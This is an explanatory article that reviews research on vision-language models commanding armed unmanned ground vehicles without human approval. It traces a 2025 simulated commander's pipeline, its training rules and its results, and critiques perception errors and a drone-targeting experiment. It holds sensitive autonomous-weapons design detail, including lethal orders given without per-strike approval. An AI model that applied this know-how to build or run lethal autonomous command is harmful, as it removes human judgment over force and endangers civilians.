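# Vision-language models as autonomous tactical commanders in ground combat: safety and reliability

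## What it means to hand tactical command to a model

A tactical commander is the person or program that tells each unit in a local fight what to do next. Armies give this job to people, mostly junior officers and sergeants, but researchers have begun to try it with vision-language models (VLMs), neural networks that take images and text as input and answer in text. In the fully autonomous version, a VLM receives a picture of the battlefield and sends orders to a team of armed unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs), with no human decision in between. Wang, Wu and Chen (2025), in *Tactical Decision for Multi–UGV Confrontation with a Vision–Language Model–Based Commander*, built such a commander in simulation and reported that it won about 80% of its fights. Companies and armies have tried related systems on real vehicles, usually with people still making some of the decisions.

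### The commander's job

Suppose five blue robots hold the southern end of an abandoned depot and five red robots are approaching from the north. Two long warehouses stand between them, with a road on the west side and a narrow yard on the east. An overhead camera shows three red robots on the road and one in the yard, while the fifth has gone behind a wall. Sending every blue robot up the road would pit five against three, but it would leave the yard open to the red robot there and perhaps to the missing one. The commander might instead order Blue 1 and Blue 2 to hold the road from cover, send Blue 3 and Blue 4 through the yard to attack the red robots on the road from behind, and keep Blue 5 back to watch the wall. Timing matters as much as who goes where. If Blue 3 and Blue 4 come out of the yard before Blue 1 and Blue 2 open fire, they face three opponents alone. The plan may last only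 half a minute, because the commander has to make a new one once Blue 1 is out of action or the missing red robot appears.

Driving Blue 3 through the yard without hitting a wall is a separate problem from tactical command, and engineers have made much progress on it. DARPA, the US defence research agency, has finished a programme called RACER, whose vehicles drive themselves off-road at speed and predict the ground ahead from incomplete information. Such a vehicle could cross the yard, but its driving software does not decide whether it should go there. Aiming is also separate, since a gun controller only keeps the weapon on the robot that Blue 3 already has orders to attack.

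Tactical command also excludes campaign planning, which determines whether the depot is worth holding and with how many robots. In *Aiwu Large Model+*, a Chinese paper on a military language model, Cui, Gao and colleagues distinguish the levels of command by procedure. Campaign and strategic command go through planning, preparation, execution and assessment, while tactical command repeats a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting for as long as the fight lasts.

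The depot in the example has no people in it. On a real battlefield, where there usually are people, the commander must also judge whether the law permits an attack on what the camera shows.

### Rules, learned policies and language

The oldest way to build a machine commander is to write rules for it, such as attacking an enemy in view and in range, or retreating when outnumbered. Anyone who can read the program can find out why it sent Blue 3 into the yard. But red can learn to exploit the rules, for example by showing one robot on the road and hiding four behind a warehouse, so that the attack rule sends blue into a trap. The programmers then add an exception, and later an exception to that exception. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations, and twenty make more than a million, with no guarantee that the rules are consistent in all of them. Wang and colleagues call the result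 an "explosion in complexity". *Construction Approach of LLM-empowered Tactical Wargame* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists poor adaptability, simplistic play and high building costs among the faults of traditional agents in tactical wargames.

Reinforcement learning replaces written rules with practice. The program plays many simulated fights, receives a reward when it does well, and adjusts its internal numbers so that the rewarded actions become more likely. The result is a policy, a function from the situation to an action. Policies adapt better than rule sets, but nobody can read the reasons for an action from their numbers. An engineer can replay the fight in which Blue 3 went into the yard and still not learn why it went. Wang and colleagues also object that these policies tend to go straight from perception to action with little strategy in between. Some designs have an upper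 program set goals for a lower one, but designers must fix in advance what can pass between the two, which makes new kinds of plan hard to produce. *Decision technology based on large language model for wargame* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), from a separate Chinese group, adds that learned wargame agents are unstable and need a great deal of computing.

Both complaints led researchers to large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that take and produce text. Developers train an LLM to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing. It can then continue a description of the depot with plausible orders, even if no programmer foresaw that depot. A VLM adds a component that converts images into the same kind of internal numbers that the network uses for words, so it can take the overhead picture as input. Flaherty's *Swarm control* describes a third type, the vision-language-action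 model, as a VLM that engineers train further on instructions, camera views and recordings of robot movement until it outputs robot commands directly.

A model can give an order in plain words, such as "Blue 3, go through the yard and attack from the east", and write a reason beside it. But the network that produced them is as opaque as a learned policy, and the written reason may not be what caused the order. Liu and colleagues propose combining language models with the older methods of rule-based decision trees, search and reinforcement learning.

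### Three degrees of delegation

How dangerous a mistaken order is depends on who has to agree to it. A lieutenant in charge of the blue robots could work with a model in three ways. In the first, decision support, the model might offer two courses of action (candidate plans stating which units do what, where and when), and the lieutenant picks one, or neither, and gives the orders. In the second, the model writes the orders, but they aren't sent until the lieutenant approves them. In the third, delegated command, the robots act on the model's orders as soon as they arrive. It is still delegated command if the lieutenant watches a screen and can call a halt.

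Military writers more often speak of a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. These terms describe the person's place in the process but can leave open whether that person approves a whole plan, each order, or each shot. An officer who approves a plan at the start and then lets the model re-task the robots as the fight changes has used the second arrangement for the plan and the third for everything after it. Command can also be separate from firing and driving. A model might move all five robots while a person controls all firing, or a person might do all the commanding while the robots drive themselves.

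### The case for handing it over

Advocates most often cite speed. American University's *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025) describes software agents that merge intelligence from several sources, read doctrine manuals, draft plans and generate courses of action, so that officers can issue commands sooner. In its author's experiments at Marine Corps University, even basic LLMs sped up staff work. The US Army reported that 32 students at its staff college, testing courses of action in a wargame with AI help, completed nine full turns in a day, compared with about two in the usual game with dice.

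These gains were in planning, where a staff has hours, and people still gave the orders. They support the first degree of delegation but are little evidence of how a model would perform in a fight where the situation changes every few seconds. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (Johansson and Riihonen, 2025) lists latency as a reason real-time use is not feasible, but that point came partly from asking a chatbot about its own uses, which is weak evidence.

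The second argument is that fewer soldiers are exposed to fire. Oliverio (2026), in *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight*, reported that soldiers at Fort Bragg tried out unmanned systems in August 2026 for breaching obstacles, one of the more exposed jobs in ground combat. Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing* describes robots doing long-range reconnaissance in place of human scouts who would have gone 12 or 15 kilometres forward. The robots provide this protection, and people could command them from the rear. A model commander helps only where there are too few people to direct the robots, or where nobody can communicate with them.

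The loss of a radio link is the strongest argument for full delegation. An officer who has lost the link cannot approve anything, so a robot that needs approval has to stop or continue with its last order. This has already happened to drones in Ukraine's war. *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, a newsletter digest, describes an attack on Russian airfields in which AI took over the flight plans of drones that had lost contact with their pilots. Ukraine estimates that the attack destroyed at least 13 planes worth $7 billion. People had already planned the mission and picked the targets, so the AI did much less than it would need to do to command a team against a moving opponent.

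The rest of the case for using a vision-language model is that people can read its orders. A lieutenant can check a sentence before approving it, and an investigator can read it afterwards, whereas a learned policy may produce only a stream of steering commands. Readable orders help both people under the first two degrees of delegation, but mostly the investigator under the third.

### Where things stood in late 2026

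Most language models that gave orders on their own were still commanding simulated units. Wang and colleagues' commander, for example, sends orders to simulated robots without anyone's approval. Another Chinese project combined an LLM with reinforcement learning to direct a drone in air combat, revising its tactics up to ten times a second. The Decoder's *Chinese researchers experiment with LLMs to control military drones* reported that the project was in the testing phase. Chen's *Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander* describes a "virtual commander" that leads entire simulated wars at a Chinese military college. Its developers confine it to the laboratory because China forbids AI to lead its armed forces.

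The best-known Chinese system of 2026 advises a human commander, although headlines suggested it did more. Bo Huang and other researchers at the National University of Defence Technology described it in March in the journal *Command Control and Simulation*, according to CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026). The agent combines LLMs with live battlefield data, picks out important reports, and shows the commander of a battalion (several hundred soldiers) where the danger is and what information is still missing. The researchers have built it into a command platform for battalions and tested it in a simulated beach landing against five military experts with an average of 12 years' service.

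Accounts of that test disagree on what its two widely reported figures measure. CW Pakistan reports that the agent let the command team act 43% faster than before, which compares a team with the tool to a team without it. The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation*, relaying the South China Morning Post, reports that the agent itself decided 43% faster than experienced commanders. Neither account gives the actual times, so "43% faster" could mean that a decision that used to take ten minutes would take 5.7 minutes, or about 7 if the number of decisions per hour rose by 43%. The other figure, over 90% accuracy, refers in one account to the agent's recall of vital data under electronic jamming and in the other to its success at identifying relevant information. Neither account defines accuracy as the share of decisions that were good.

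A dispute over another paper in the same journal is a further reason to read these results carefully. In January 2024 the South China Morning Post reported on that paper, about a military laboratory and commercial language models, and shares in Baidu, which the report named, fell 11.5% in a day. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* argued that the newspaper had read far more into the paper than it contained. The battalion agent's results come from only five experts and one scenario, so they are promising for a staff tool but are no evidence about delegated command.

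China's official line also requires AI to stay in an advisory role. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles in the Chinese military's newspaper. The number asserting that human commanders have final authority over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, faster than the newspaper's overall coverage of AI. Lim takes this as evidence of institutional commitment but not of sincerity. Lim also sees pressure to give AI a larger role, because purges have removed most of the top commanders with operational experience and AI appeals to a leadership that does not trust those who remain.

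American exercises in 2026 used real ground robots but left command with people. At Fort Knox on 15 October, DARPA ran four self-driving vehicles as a team. According to the Taiwanese report *美國防部測試人機協作戰車 AI偵測目標人類握攻擊權* (商傳媒, 2026), an operator received satellite images of a simulated threat and sent the team to look. The lead vehicle identified a possible target by itself, then stopped and waited. Two others moved up to cover it, and a human-controlled launcher fired a simulated rocket at a target about 300 yards away. *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) describes robots that can coordinate attacks, but Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* notes that a human operator had to approve any engagement. A month later, *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany* (Singsit, 2026) reported a live-fire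 demonstration that combined drone strikes, uncrewed ground vehicles and existing missile systems.

Scout AI, a Californian defence company founded in 2024, has gone further with language models on real hardware. In February 2026 it demonstrated its Fury Orchestrator controlling one ground vehicle and several drones. According to the company (Scout AI, 2026), a commander typed in an objective, and Fury wrote a mission plan and submitted it for approval. Fury then assigned each vehicle its task in natural language, monitored progress, and changed the plan as the situation changed. When one drone found the target vehicle, Fury redirected the others and arranged the next steps itself, with a person supervising.

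TechSpot's *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality* describes the end of what appears to be the same demonstration. A model with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) made the plan and assigned tasks to models about a tenth its size on the vehicles. One drone then blew itself up against an empty truck without real-time human intervention. The two accounts are consistent if the human approval covered the plan and not the strike. Fury therefore gives orders with permission at the outset and, on this evidence, without it afterwards. The truck did not move or shoot back, and the company said the system was at least a year from being ready for deployment. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told reporters that the United States needs to pursue such work to stay competitive, but that it is hard to verify that these models behave reliably.

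In combat, the nearest thing to a machine tactical commander is the small drone swarm that Ukraine uses against Russian soldiers and equipment. According to *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, the drones coordinate under a single pilot and can attack autonomously, but people decide on lethal force beforehand. "You set the target and they do the rest," a Ukrainian officer said. The drones divide up parts of an attack without human input, so machines already make some tactical decisions. But a person chooses the target, and the account doesn't mention a language model reading the battlefield and deciding which robot should hold the road and which should go through the yard. American forces have also used AI in war, in the Maven targeting system, where the difficulty is human oversight.

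## How one published commander turns a picture into orders

In July 2025, Wang and colleagues at the Beijing Institute of Technology and Beihang University described their simulated commander in enough detail to trace one order from the camera image to the vehicle's movement. A vision-language model first describes the scene, and a smaller language model then turns the description into orders.

### From the camera to the wheels

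A camera above the arena covers all of it, and software converts the view into a flat map of the obstacles and both teams. This commander's job is much easier than that of the commander at the depot, because no red robot can be hidden behind a wall. The same laboratory has also worked with less information. In *Rule-Based Conflict-Free Decision Framework in Swarm Confrontation*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave each robot a detection range of only 2 metres in a simulated contest between teams.

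The map goes to Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with about 7 billion parameters. According to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), the model divides an image into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, then merges every four neighbouring squares into a block of 28 by 28 pixels before they reach the part of the network that writes text. If the map of a 30-metre arena were 1,120 pixels wide, each block would span 75 centimetres of ground, enough to contain a robot and an obstacle next to it. The model can still locate things within a block, and Alibaba trained it to give positions as image coordinates. But its developers list "poor fine-grained visual perception" among the weaknesses of vision-language models in general.

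Wang and colleagues trained this model to describe the map at three levels. The first lists every robot's coordinates, team and status. The second covers each robot's surroundings, including which opponents are near, whether they have a line of sight, and which obstacles are in the way. The third divides the arena into regions and gives the spread of both teams and a written assessment of the situation in each. For example, a description might place Blue 3 near the centre, with a red robot close by but hidden by an obstacle, and rate the centre as favouring red.

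The second model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, has less than half as many parameters and works only from this text. It writes one order for each blue robot, giving the robot's name, a type of action and the next waypoint to drive to. The actions include attack, support, retreat, contain, intercept and lure. For example, Blue 3 might get "lure" and a waypoint further back, while Blue 4 gets "intercept" and a waypoint beside the route that a pursuing red robot would take. An ordinary motion controller and a path-planning program then drive each robot to its waypoint. The orders contain no separate permission to fire. Robots engage opponents that come within their attack radius and field of view, so an order to drive up to a red robot is in practice also the decision to attack it.

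Splitting the work between two models makes a bad order easier to explain afterward, because an investigator can compare the first model's description with the map. If the description puts Blue 3 on the wrong side of an obstacle, the error began with the first model. If the description is right, the second model reasoned badly from it. But nothing makes that comparison during the fight. The second model has no image to check the description against, and Wang and colleagues consider it an advantage that the text needs no post-processing before the second model uses it.

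### Learning from eleven rules

The models learned this task from examples with answers written by a program. Wang and colleagues call this program an expert system and use it as a stand-in for human reasoning. The program takes the positions of all the robots, calculates three kinds of score, and applies eleven rules to choose an action for each blue robot.

The threat score rates each red robot by its position, the tactical weight of its zone and the balance of forces around it. The danger value rates how exposed each blue robot is, based on the number of opponents and teammates nearby, how close they are, how they are moving and whether they have a line of sight. The cost of attack for a given blue robot and red target depends on the distance between them, how far the blue robot would have to turn, the target's threat score and whether the target is in view. A joint version for two blue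 robots attacking together also depends on the directions they would come from.

Four rules have first priority:

- If only one red robot is left, attack it.
- If only one blue robot is left against several red ones, retreat.
- If a red robot is within engagement range and in view, attack it.
- If a red robot is close but out of view, retreat.

The next three rules are for pairs of blue robots, which can surround a target, lure it into an ambush or attack it together. The last four cover a robot acting alone. It attacks if the danger to itself, the threat from the target and the cost are all low. Otherwise it contains an opponent, supports a teammate or retreats.

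Ranking the rules matters because several can apply at once. Dong and colleagues write that when nothing settles a conflict between conditions, robots switch back and forth between incompatible actions or get stuck in one.

The scores count only red robots, blue robots, zones and lines of sight, so they don't account for civilians or buildings that nobody may hit. A red robot is either in the fight or eliminated, so the program cannot represent an opponent who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Two of the four top rules order an attack whatever the red robot is doing, and one of those applies to the last opponent left. None of the eleven rules leads to holding fire or asking a person. This does no harm in an empty arena with uncrewed robots, but the model learned what a good order is from these examples, and none of them shows it declining an attack because of who is there.

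The scores also ignore uncertainty. They treat each position as exact, so a red robot whose location is a guess counts as much as one in plain view. Some of the same researchers had addressed uncertainty in an earlier paper, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Swarm Confrontation with High Uncertainty* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024). It describes a learned commander with one layer that assigned targets and another that planned paths. That commander estimated its own uncertainty and made the two layers exchange information more often as the uncertainty grew, a mechanism with no equivalent in the later commander.

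Wang and colleagues used the program's answers to fine-tune both models by low-rank adaptation, which saves computation by training a small set of added parameters instead of the original ones. The vision-language model was trained in two rounds. In the first, the researchers let its image-reading layers change so that it learned to recognise and locate the robots in this kind of map. In the second, they froze those layers and trained the rest to write the three-level description. The language model first learned from worked examples that set out a chain of reasoning before the order. It then went through direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers to the same situation and makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. The expert system's priorities determined which answer was better.

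The commander therefore still relies on rule-based methods for its training. Wang and colleagues criticise rule sets for growing too complex and adapting badly, yet they used one to define good tactics for their model. They hoped the model could apply the same tactics to situations the rules handle badly. They also switched the expert system off after training, so no rule checks an order before a robot carries it out. A model that has learned to retreat from a hidden opponent will usually do so, but no rule corrects it if it doesn't.

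### The arena and the opponents

Each simulated fight took place in a rectangle 30 metres by 16. Five blue robots and five red ones started at random positions among square obstacles 30 centimetres wide. A robot could drive at up to 2 metres per second and hit an opponent only within 1 metre. A single hit eliminated a robot, which then stayed in place as an obstacle. The fight ended when one team had no robots left or after 200 seconds (2,000 steps of a tenth of a second).

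The robots have an attack radius of 1 metre, so they must manoeuvre very close to an opponent to attack it. They cannot cover a road from behind a wall, as Blue 1 and Blue 2 did at the depot, and an opponent 5 metres away is no immediate danger. The launcher in the Fort Knox exercise fired at a target about 300 yards away, and tactics that work in the arena may not carry over to weapons with that range.

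Red followed one of two fixed policies, one based on rules and the other learned through reinforcement learning (RL). Wang and colleagues do not say whether the rules were the same eleven that trained their model, or whether the RL policy was the one they cite from Wu and colleagues. They ran ten independent experiments for each pairing of a blue commander with a red policy. For comparison, they also tested blue under each of the two fixed policies and under a single VLM that handled both perception and decisions, after the same training from the expert system.

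### What the commander scored

The table gives the main five-against-five results. The first figure in each cell is for fights against the rule-based opponent, and the second is for fights against the RL opponent.

| Blue commander | Win rate | Survival rate | Recall | Decision time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 58% / 72% | 0.56 / 0.76 | – | – |
| RL policy | 67% / 56% | 0.78 / 0.67 | – | – |
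| Single VLM, no expert training | 63% / 67% | 0.62 / 0.69 | 0.57 / 0.56 | 26.40 / 33.48 |
| VLM and LLM, no expert training | 67% / 71% | 0.73 / 0.79 | 0.72 / 0.78 | 24.83 / 29.35 |
| Single VLM, expert training | 67% / 71% | 0.79 / 0.85 | 0.67 / 0.76 | 17.80 / 20.84 |
| VLM and LLM, expert training (the full system) | 83% / 80% | 0.90 / 0.86 | 0.76 / 0.79 | 15.43 / 14.49 |

The full system had the highest win rate against both opponents, at 83% against the rule-based team and 80% against the RL team, compared with 67% and 71% for the single trained VLM. Its lead over fixed rules was 25 percentage points against the rule-based team but only 8 points against the RL team, where fixed rules did slightly better than the single trained VLM.

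The results for the two fixed policies are also hard to reconcile. When blue used rules and red used the RL policy, blue won 72% of fights. When the teams swapped policies, blue won 67%. The teams had identical robots and random starting positions, so if rules beat the RL policy in 72% of fights, the RL policy should beat rules in at most 28%. Either blue had some advantage that the paper does not describe, or ten experiments per pairing were too few to give reliable win rates. Such an advantage would also have raised the commander's win rates of 83% and 80%.

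Wang and colleagues describe the survival rate as the average proportion of blue robots that survive, but their formula divides the average number of blue survivors by the average number of survivors on both sides, so an even result is 0.5. A rate of 0.90 could therefore mean that blue lost few of its robots (an average of 4.5 blue and 0.5 red survivors) or almost two thirds of them (1.8 and 0.2).

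The paper measures perception by recall, precision and hallucination rate. Recall is normally the share of things in the picture that the model reported correctly, and precision is the share of its reports that were correct. The full system had recall of 0.76 and 0.79, precision of 0.68 and 0.79, and hallucination rates of 0.24 and 0.21. The single trained VLM did worse on all three, with recall of 0.67 and 0.76, precision of 0.61 and 0.75, and hallucination rates of 0.33 and 0.24.

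A hallucination is a false report, so its rate should equal one minus the precision. In all four cases it equals exactly one minus the recall, and a later chart repeats the recall figures under the label "precision". The simplest explanation is that the researchers swapped two column labels in their table. Whether or not they did, one of the two error rates against the rule-based opponent was 24% and the other was 32%. Wang and colleagues do not say how close a reported position had to be to count as correct, which matters when a robot's reach is 1 metre.

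The paper reports that the two-model design cut average decision time by approximately 25% compared with the single trained VLM. The reduction was 13% against the rule-based opponent and 30% against the RL opponent, which averages to about 22%. Decisions still took around 15 seconds, long enough for a robot at top speed to drive the length of the arena.

Compared with an untrained single VLM, adding the language model or expert training alone raised the win rate by 4 points against each opponent. Doing both raised it by 20 points against the rule-based team and 13 against the RL team. Splitting the work between the two models improved recall more than expert training did. Without any expert training, it raised recall from 0.57 to 0.72 against the rule-based team and from 0.56 to 0.78 against the RL team. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the VLM no longer having to plan and write long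 answers while also reading the map. Expert training improved speed more, cutting the single VLM's decision time by about a third.

Even the untrained VLM, which had recall below 0.6 and took about half a minute to decide, won 63% and 67% of its fights. A commander that slow and inaccurate should struggle against a capable opponent, so these results suggest that the opponents were weak, that blue had an advantage, or that much of the fighting did not depend on the model. Another useful test would have given the language model the robots' true positions from the simulator, to measure how much errors in the description lowered the win rate.

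### How much of the fight the model decided

The decision model chose about two thirds of the blue robots' actions. Wang and colleagues call this share the driving rate. They don't report it, but they do report a "decision gain index", which is the survival rate divided by the driving rate. Dividing the survival rate by the index gives a driving rate of 0.90 / 1.30 = 0.69 against the rule-based opponent and 0.86 / 1.32 = 0.65 against the RL opponent.

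It is unclear what chose the remaining third of the robots' actions. Wang and colleagues explain only that the model does not decide at every step. Their chart of one fight marks when each blue robot was acting on the model's decisions, striking, dead, or in a state labelled "decision failure". They never define that label. It could mean that the model gave no usable order or that its order arrived too late, and these problems would need different remedies. If the robots kept moving towards their last waypoint when the model was not deciding, it still controlled them indirectly. If another program took over, that program contributed to the wins.

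The index is a poor measure of a commander because it rises when the model makes fewer of the decisions, as well as when the robots survive more often. A commander that made half as many of the decisions with the same survival rate would score twice as high. The fixed rules and the RL policy each have an index equal to their survival rate, which means they made every decision, which lowers their scores relative to a commander that made fewer. Wang and colleagues also list the index among their fine-tuning targets but do not explain how it entered the training.

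Early in the paper's one worked example, the first model gave wrong coordinates for two blue robots, and the error directly affected the orders those robots received next. Later, in what Wang and colleagues consider its best decision, the language model sent two blue robots round opposite sides of the obstacles to encircle two red ones, instead of having both attack a single red robot from the same exit. Blue went on to eliminate red robots. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of tactical potential beyond the expert system's. But one of the eleven rules already has two robots contain an opponent from well-separated positions, so the manoeuvre may be closer to the training examples than they suggest. They also conclude that the language model can tolerate errors in the description, but a single fight that blue was winning is weak evidence for that.

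### More robots in the same arena

Wang and colleagues then tested the commander, still trained only on five against five, with seven and nine robots on each side, and its advantage shrank quickly. Against the rule-based opponent, its survival rate fell from 0.90 to 0.58 with seven a side and 0.54 with nine. Against the RL opponent, it fell from 0.86 to 0.67 and then 0.59. At nine a side, blue was losing robots almost as fast as red. The single trained VLM did no better overall, with rates of 0.50 and 0.49 at nine a side, though it did better than the full system against the rule-based opponent at seven a side (0.67 versus 0.58). The paper gives no win rates for the larger fights.

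The paper nevertheless describes the results as evidence of robustness for large-scale unmanned systems. It cites perception, where the full system correctly described between 0.72 and 0.79 of the scene at every size. Decision time rose with the number of robots, more steeply for the single VLM.

If perception accuracy held steady while survival fell sharply, perception errors are unlikely to be the whole cause. The same error rate produces more errors when there are more robots to describe. At 25%, that is two or three mistakes among ten robots and four or five among eighteen. The language model also had to coordinate more robots than in any of its training examples, and its orders took longer to arrive. The experiment cannot separate these causes, but the coordination problem and the delay would remain even with a perfect description of the map.

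### The limits its authors state

The main limitation Wang and colleagues acknowledge is that the perception model can misplace robots or hallucinate in crowded scenes, which will probably mislead the planner. They plan to improve perception and then extend the approach to broader applications. They do not discuss what the expert system's scores omit, or how the commander should treat people in the arena. *WARBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for military language models, suggests that such gaps are common. According to the paper, researchers judge these systems mostly by tactical success and seldom by the legal and ethical limits they should keep to.

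The commander was also tested only in simulation, although the laboratory had the robots for a real trial. Dong and colleagues tested their own decision method in a contest between six real ground vehicles armed with laser emitters. The method directed three red vehicles against three blue ones that followed fixed rules. A motion-capture system supplied every vehicle's exact position, so the test skipped the step at which the vision-language commander makes its acknowledged errors. A real trial of the commander would need a camera with a clear view of the whole battlefield and a way to turn that view into a map as clean as the simulated one.

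Two of the three researchers, Wang and Chen, have since worked on another weakness, the model's delay. Their *Robust MLLM-Based Decision Making for Swarm Confrontation Under Uncertain Constraints* (2026) compensates for it by predicting the robots' movements. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes a successor to the underlying models, released in December 2026, with 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active at a time. Developers can run it locally and adjust how much it reasons before answering. A commander built on it would probably read the map better than the 2025 system did, but if it learned from the same eleven rules, it would still have no examples of holding fire.

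## Errors in seeing the battlefield

A vision-language model writes its description of a battlefield one piece of text at a time, basing each new word or coordinate on both the image and the text it has already written. It may add a fifth red robot to the list partly because the descriptions in its training usually had five. An ordinary object detector gives each region it marks a confidence score, so an engineer can discard detections below a chosen threshold. A sentence such as "Red 4 is active at (12, 7)" has no such score, and the model uses the same kind of sentence for a robot half hidden by a wall as for one in the open.

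### Missed, invented, misplaced and misjudged units

*RSHallu* (2026), a test of models on overhead images, sorts false statements into three groups: objects that are absent or belong to another category, wrong attributes such as colour or position, and wrong relations between objects. *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also counts omissions. In one of its examples a model invented a swing on an empty patch of ground, and in another it overlooked vehicles entering a car park. Omissions need a separate count because a description that leaves out a red robot may contain no false statements, and so can have a hallucination rate of zero.

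At the depot, any of these errors would spoil the plan. If the description misses the red robot in the yard, Blue 3 and Blue 4 drive into it unprepared. If it invents a robot behind the wall, Blue 5 stays back to guard against it and the team fights with four. If it puts a red robot on the wrong side of a warehouse, an attack planned from behind can become a frontal one. Status covers whether a robot still works, which way it faces and which team it belongs to. The commander would waste an attack on a wreck described as active, and would leave a working red robot behind the blue team if it was described as a wreck. If the description swaps two robots' teams, the commander may order a blue robot to attack another blue robot.

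### What a text-only commander cannot get back

If the VLM writes the same description whether or not a red robot is waiting behind the west warehouse, the language model that gives the orders has no basis for treating the two situations differently. Better tactics or a larger language model would not fix this, because the orders depend on the battlefield only through the description and so cannot contain more information about the battlefield than the description does. Information theorists call this limit the data processing inequality.

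A better language model could still detect contradictions. In Wang and colleagues' arena, eliminated robots stay on the map, so a description of nine robots in a five-against-five fight must be incomplete. A robot that appears to have jumped 20 metres since the last description also suggests an error. But their commander's formula bases each set of orders on the current description alone, and the language model cannot trigger another look at the arena. It might detect that a robot is missing, but it could only guess the robot's position.

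Wang and colleagues' single VLM did worse than the pair of models, even though giving one model both the image and the decision removes this bottleneck in principle. Access to the image therefore did not make up for the extra work of doing both tasks.

An incomplete picture can be worse than none. In *Drone-PUR*, Wu, Cao and colleagues (2026) covered small parts of drone images with grey patches and asked two models to draw conclusions from what remained. On questions that combined a colour image with a thermal one, the models scored about 4 and 5 percentage points lower with four key details hidden than with no images at all. Hiding unimportant areas of the same size and shape did much less harm. The researchers suggest that the remaining content misled the models. A model acting as commander could be misled in the same way if the description it receives omits an important robot.

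### The chance that every unit is right

Even a small error rate per unit makes at least one error likely when there are many units. Suppose a model describes each unit correctly with probability 0.79, the best recall that Wang and colleagues report, and that its errors are independent. The chance that it describes all *n* units correctly is then 0.79ⁿ, which is about 31% for five units and 12% for nine. Including both teams doubles the number of units, and the chance falls to about 9% for ten and 1.4% for eighteen. To get all ten units right nine times out of ten, a model would need about 99% accuracy on each.

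These figures are illustrative, since the paper does not define exactly what counts towards recall. Many errors are also harmless, such as misplacing a robot by half a metre when it is far from the fighting.

The independence assumption is probably wrong as well. Wang and colleagues saw position errors when several robots clustered, especially behind obstacles. If errors tend to occur together, the average number per description stays the same, but fewer descriptions contain any. In the extreme case, where the model gets either every unit right or every unit wrong, 79% of descriptions would be perfect.

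In a less extreme and more realistic example, the robots are spread out two thirds of the time, and the model gets each one right with probability 0.95. The rest of the time they are bunched together, and the probability is 0.47. The average is still 0.79, but the share of perfect five-unit descriptions rises from 31% to 52%. While the robots are bunched, only about 2% are perfect. The descriptions would therefore be worst when the orders mattered most, because robots gather around obstacles to hide, to set an ambush or because they are about to meet an opponent.

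### An experiment that separates seeing from deciding

In *Synthesizing the Kill Chain*, Barkley, George and Barati Farimani (2026) of Carnegie Mellon University gave several models the same reports and compared their choices to tell bad descriptions from bad reasoning. They recorded 55 ten-second clips from the video game Battlefield 6, filmed as if from a small drone. A detector called Grounding DINO searched each clip for a "military tank" and passed on the frame with the highest confidence score.

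Four small VLMs then examined the frames: two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL and two of Google's Gemma3, with between 4 and 12 billion parameters each. They ran on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of graphics memory and were quantised, meaning their parameters were stored at lower precision, in this case 4 bits. Quantisation lets a model fit on edge hardware, the small computers that a vehicle or unit can carry.

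The models first took three tests of perception. They had to reject trucks and excavators that the detector had mistaken for tanks, say whether a vehicle was operational or destroyed, and tell a tank from an infantry fighting vehicle, which is lighter and carries troops.

In the main experiment, a model acted as scout and then as commander. The scout wrote separate reports on a working tank, trucks and a destroyed tank. The commander read only these reports and chose where to send a single anti-tank drone. Each model first worked from its own reports. In a second round, every commander received Qwen3-VL-8B's reports.

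| Test | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting vehicles that are not tanks (15 clips) | 100% | 100% | 80% | 93% |
| Operational or destroyed (40 clips) | 97.5% | 95% | 47.5% | 70% |
| Tank or infantry fighting vehicle (20 clips) | 85% | 90% | 55% | 70% |
| Correct target, own reports (5 scenarios) | 100% | 100% | 40% | 20% |
| Correct target, shared reports (5 scenarios) | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

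Gemma3-12B chose correctly once in five with its own reports and every time with the shared ones. Perception errors explain the difference. It recognised all 20 destroyed vehicles but also called 12 of the 20 working ones destroyed. In one scenario it reported a working T-64 tank as destroyed and then, as commander, concluded that all three objects were wrecks. It sent the drone to the second object, although it recommended striking the third in its written explanation.

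By contrast, Gemma3-4B dropped from two correct choices to none. In one scenario, the reports clearly described a working T-72 tank, but the model sent the drone to deal with an "overturned M1A2 Abrams" that no report had mentioned. The decision stage can therefore also invent units, even when the reports are correct.

Five scenarios are too few to support all of these conclusions. A model choosing at random among three targets would get all five wrong about 13% of the time, so Gemma3-4B's fall from two to zero could easily be chance. Gemma3-12B's rise is harder to attribute to chance, because random choices would get all five right only about once in 243 tests. Even a perfect score leaves much uncertainty, since a model that is right only 55% of the time would still get five out of five in about one test in twenty.

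The task was also easy. The prompt ranked an operational tank as the greatest threat, above trucks and destroyed vehicles, so the commander only had to find the working tank in the reports. That tank was the first object in every scenario, and a model that always picked the first object would have scored 100%. It is unclear from the Qwen models' choices whether they did this, although another model, GPT-4o, graded their written reasoning as nearly perfect. The prompt also labeled every object hostile, so no model had to tell an enemy from a friend or a civilian.

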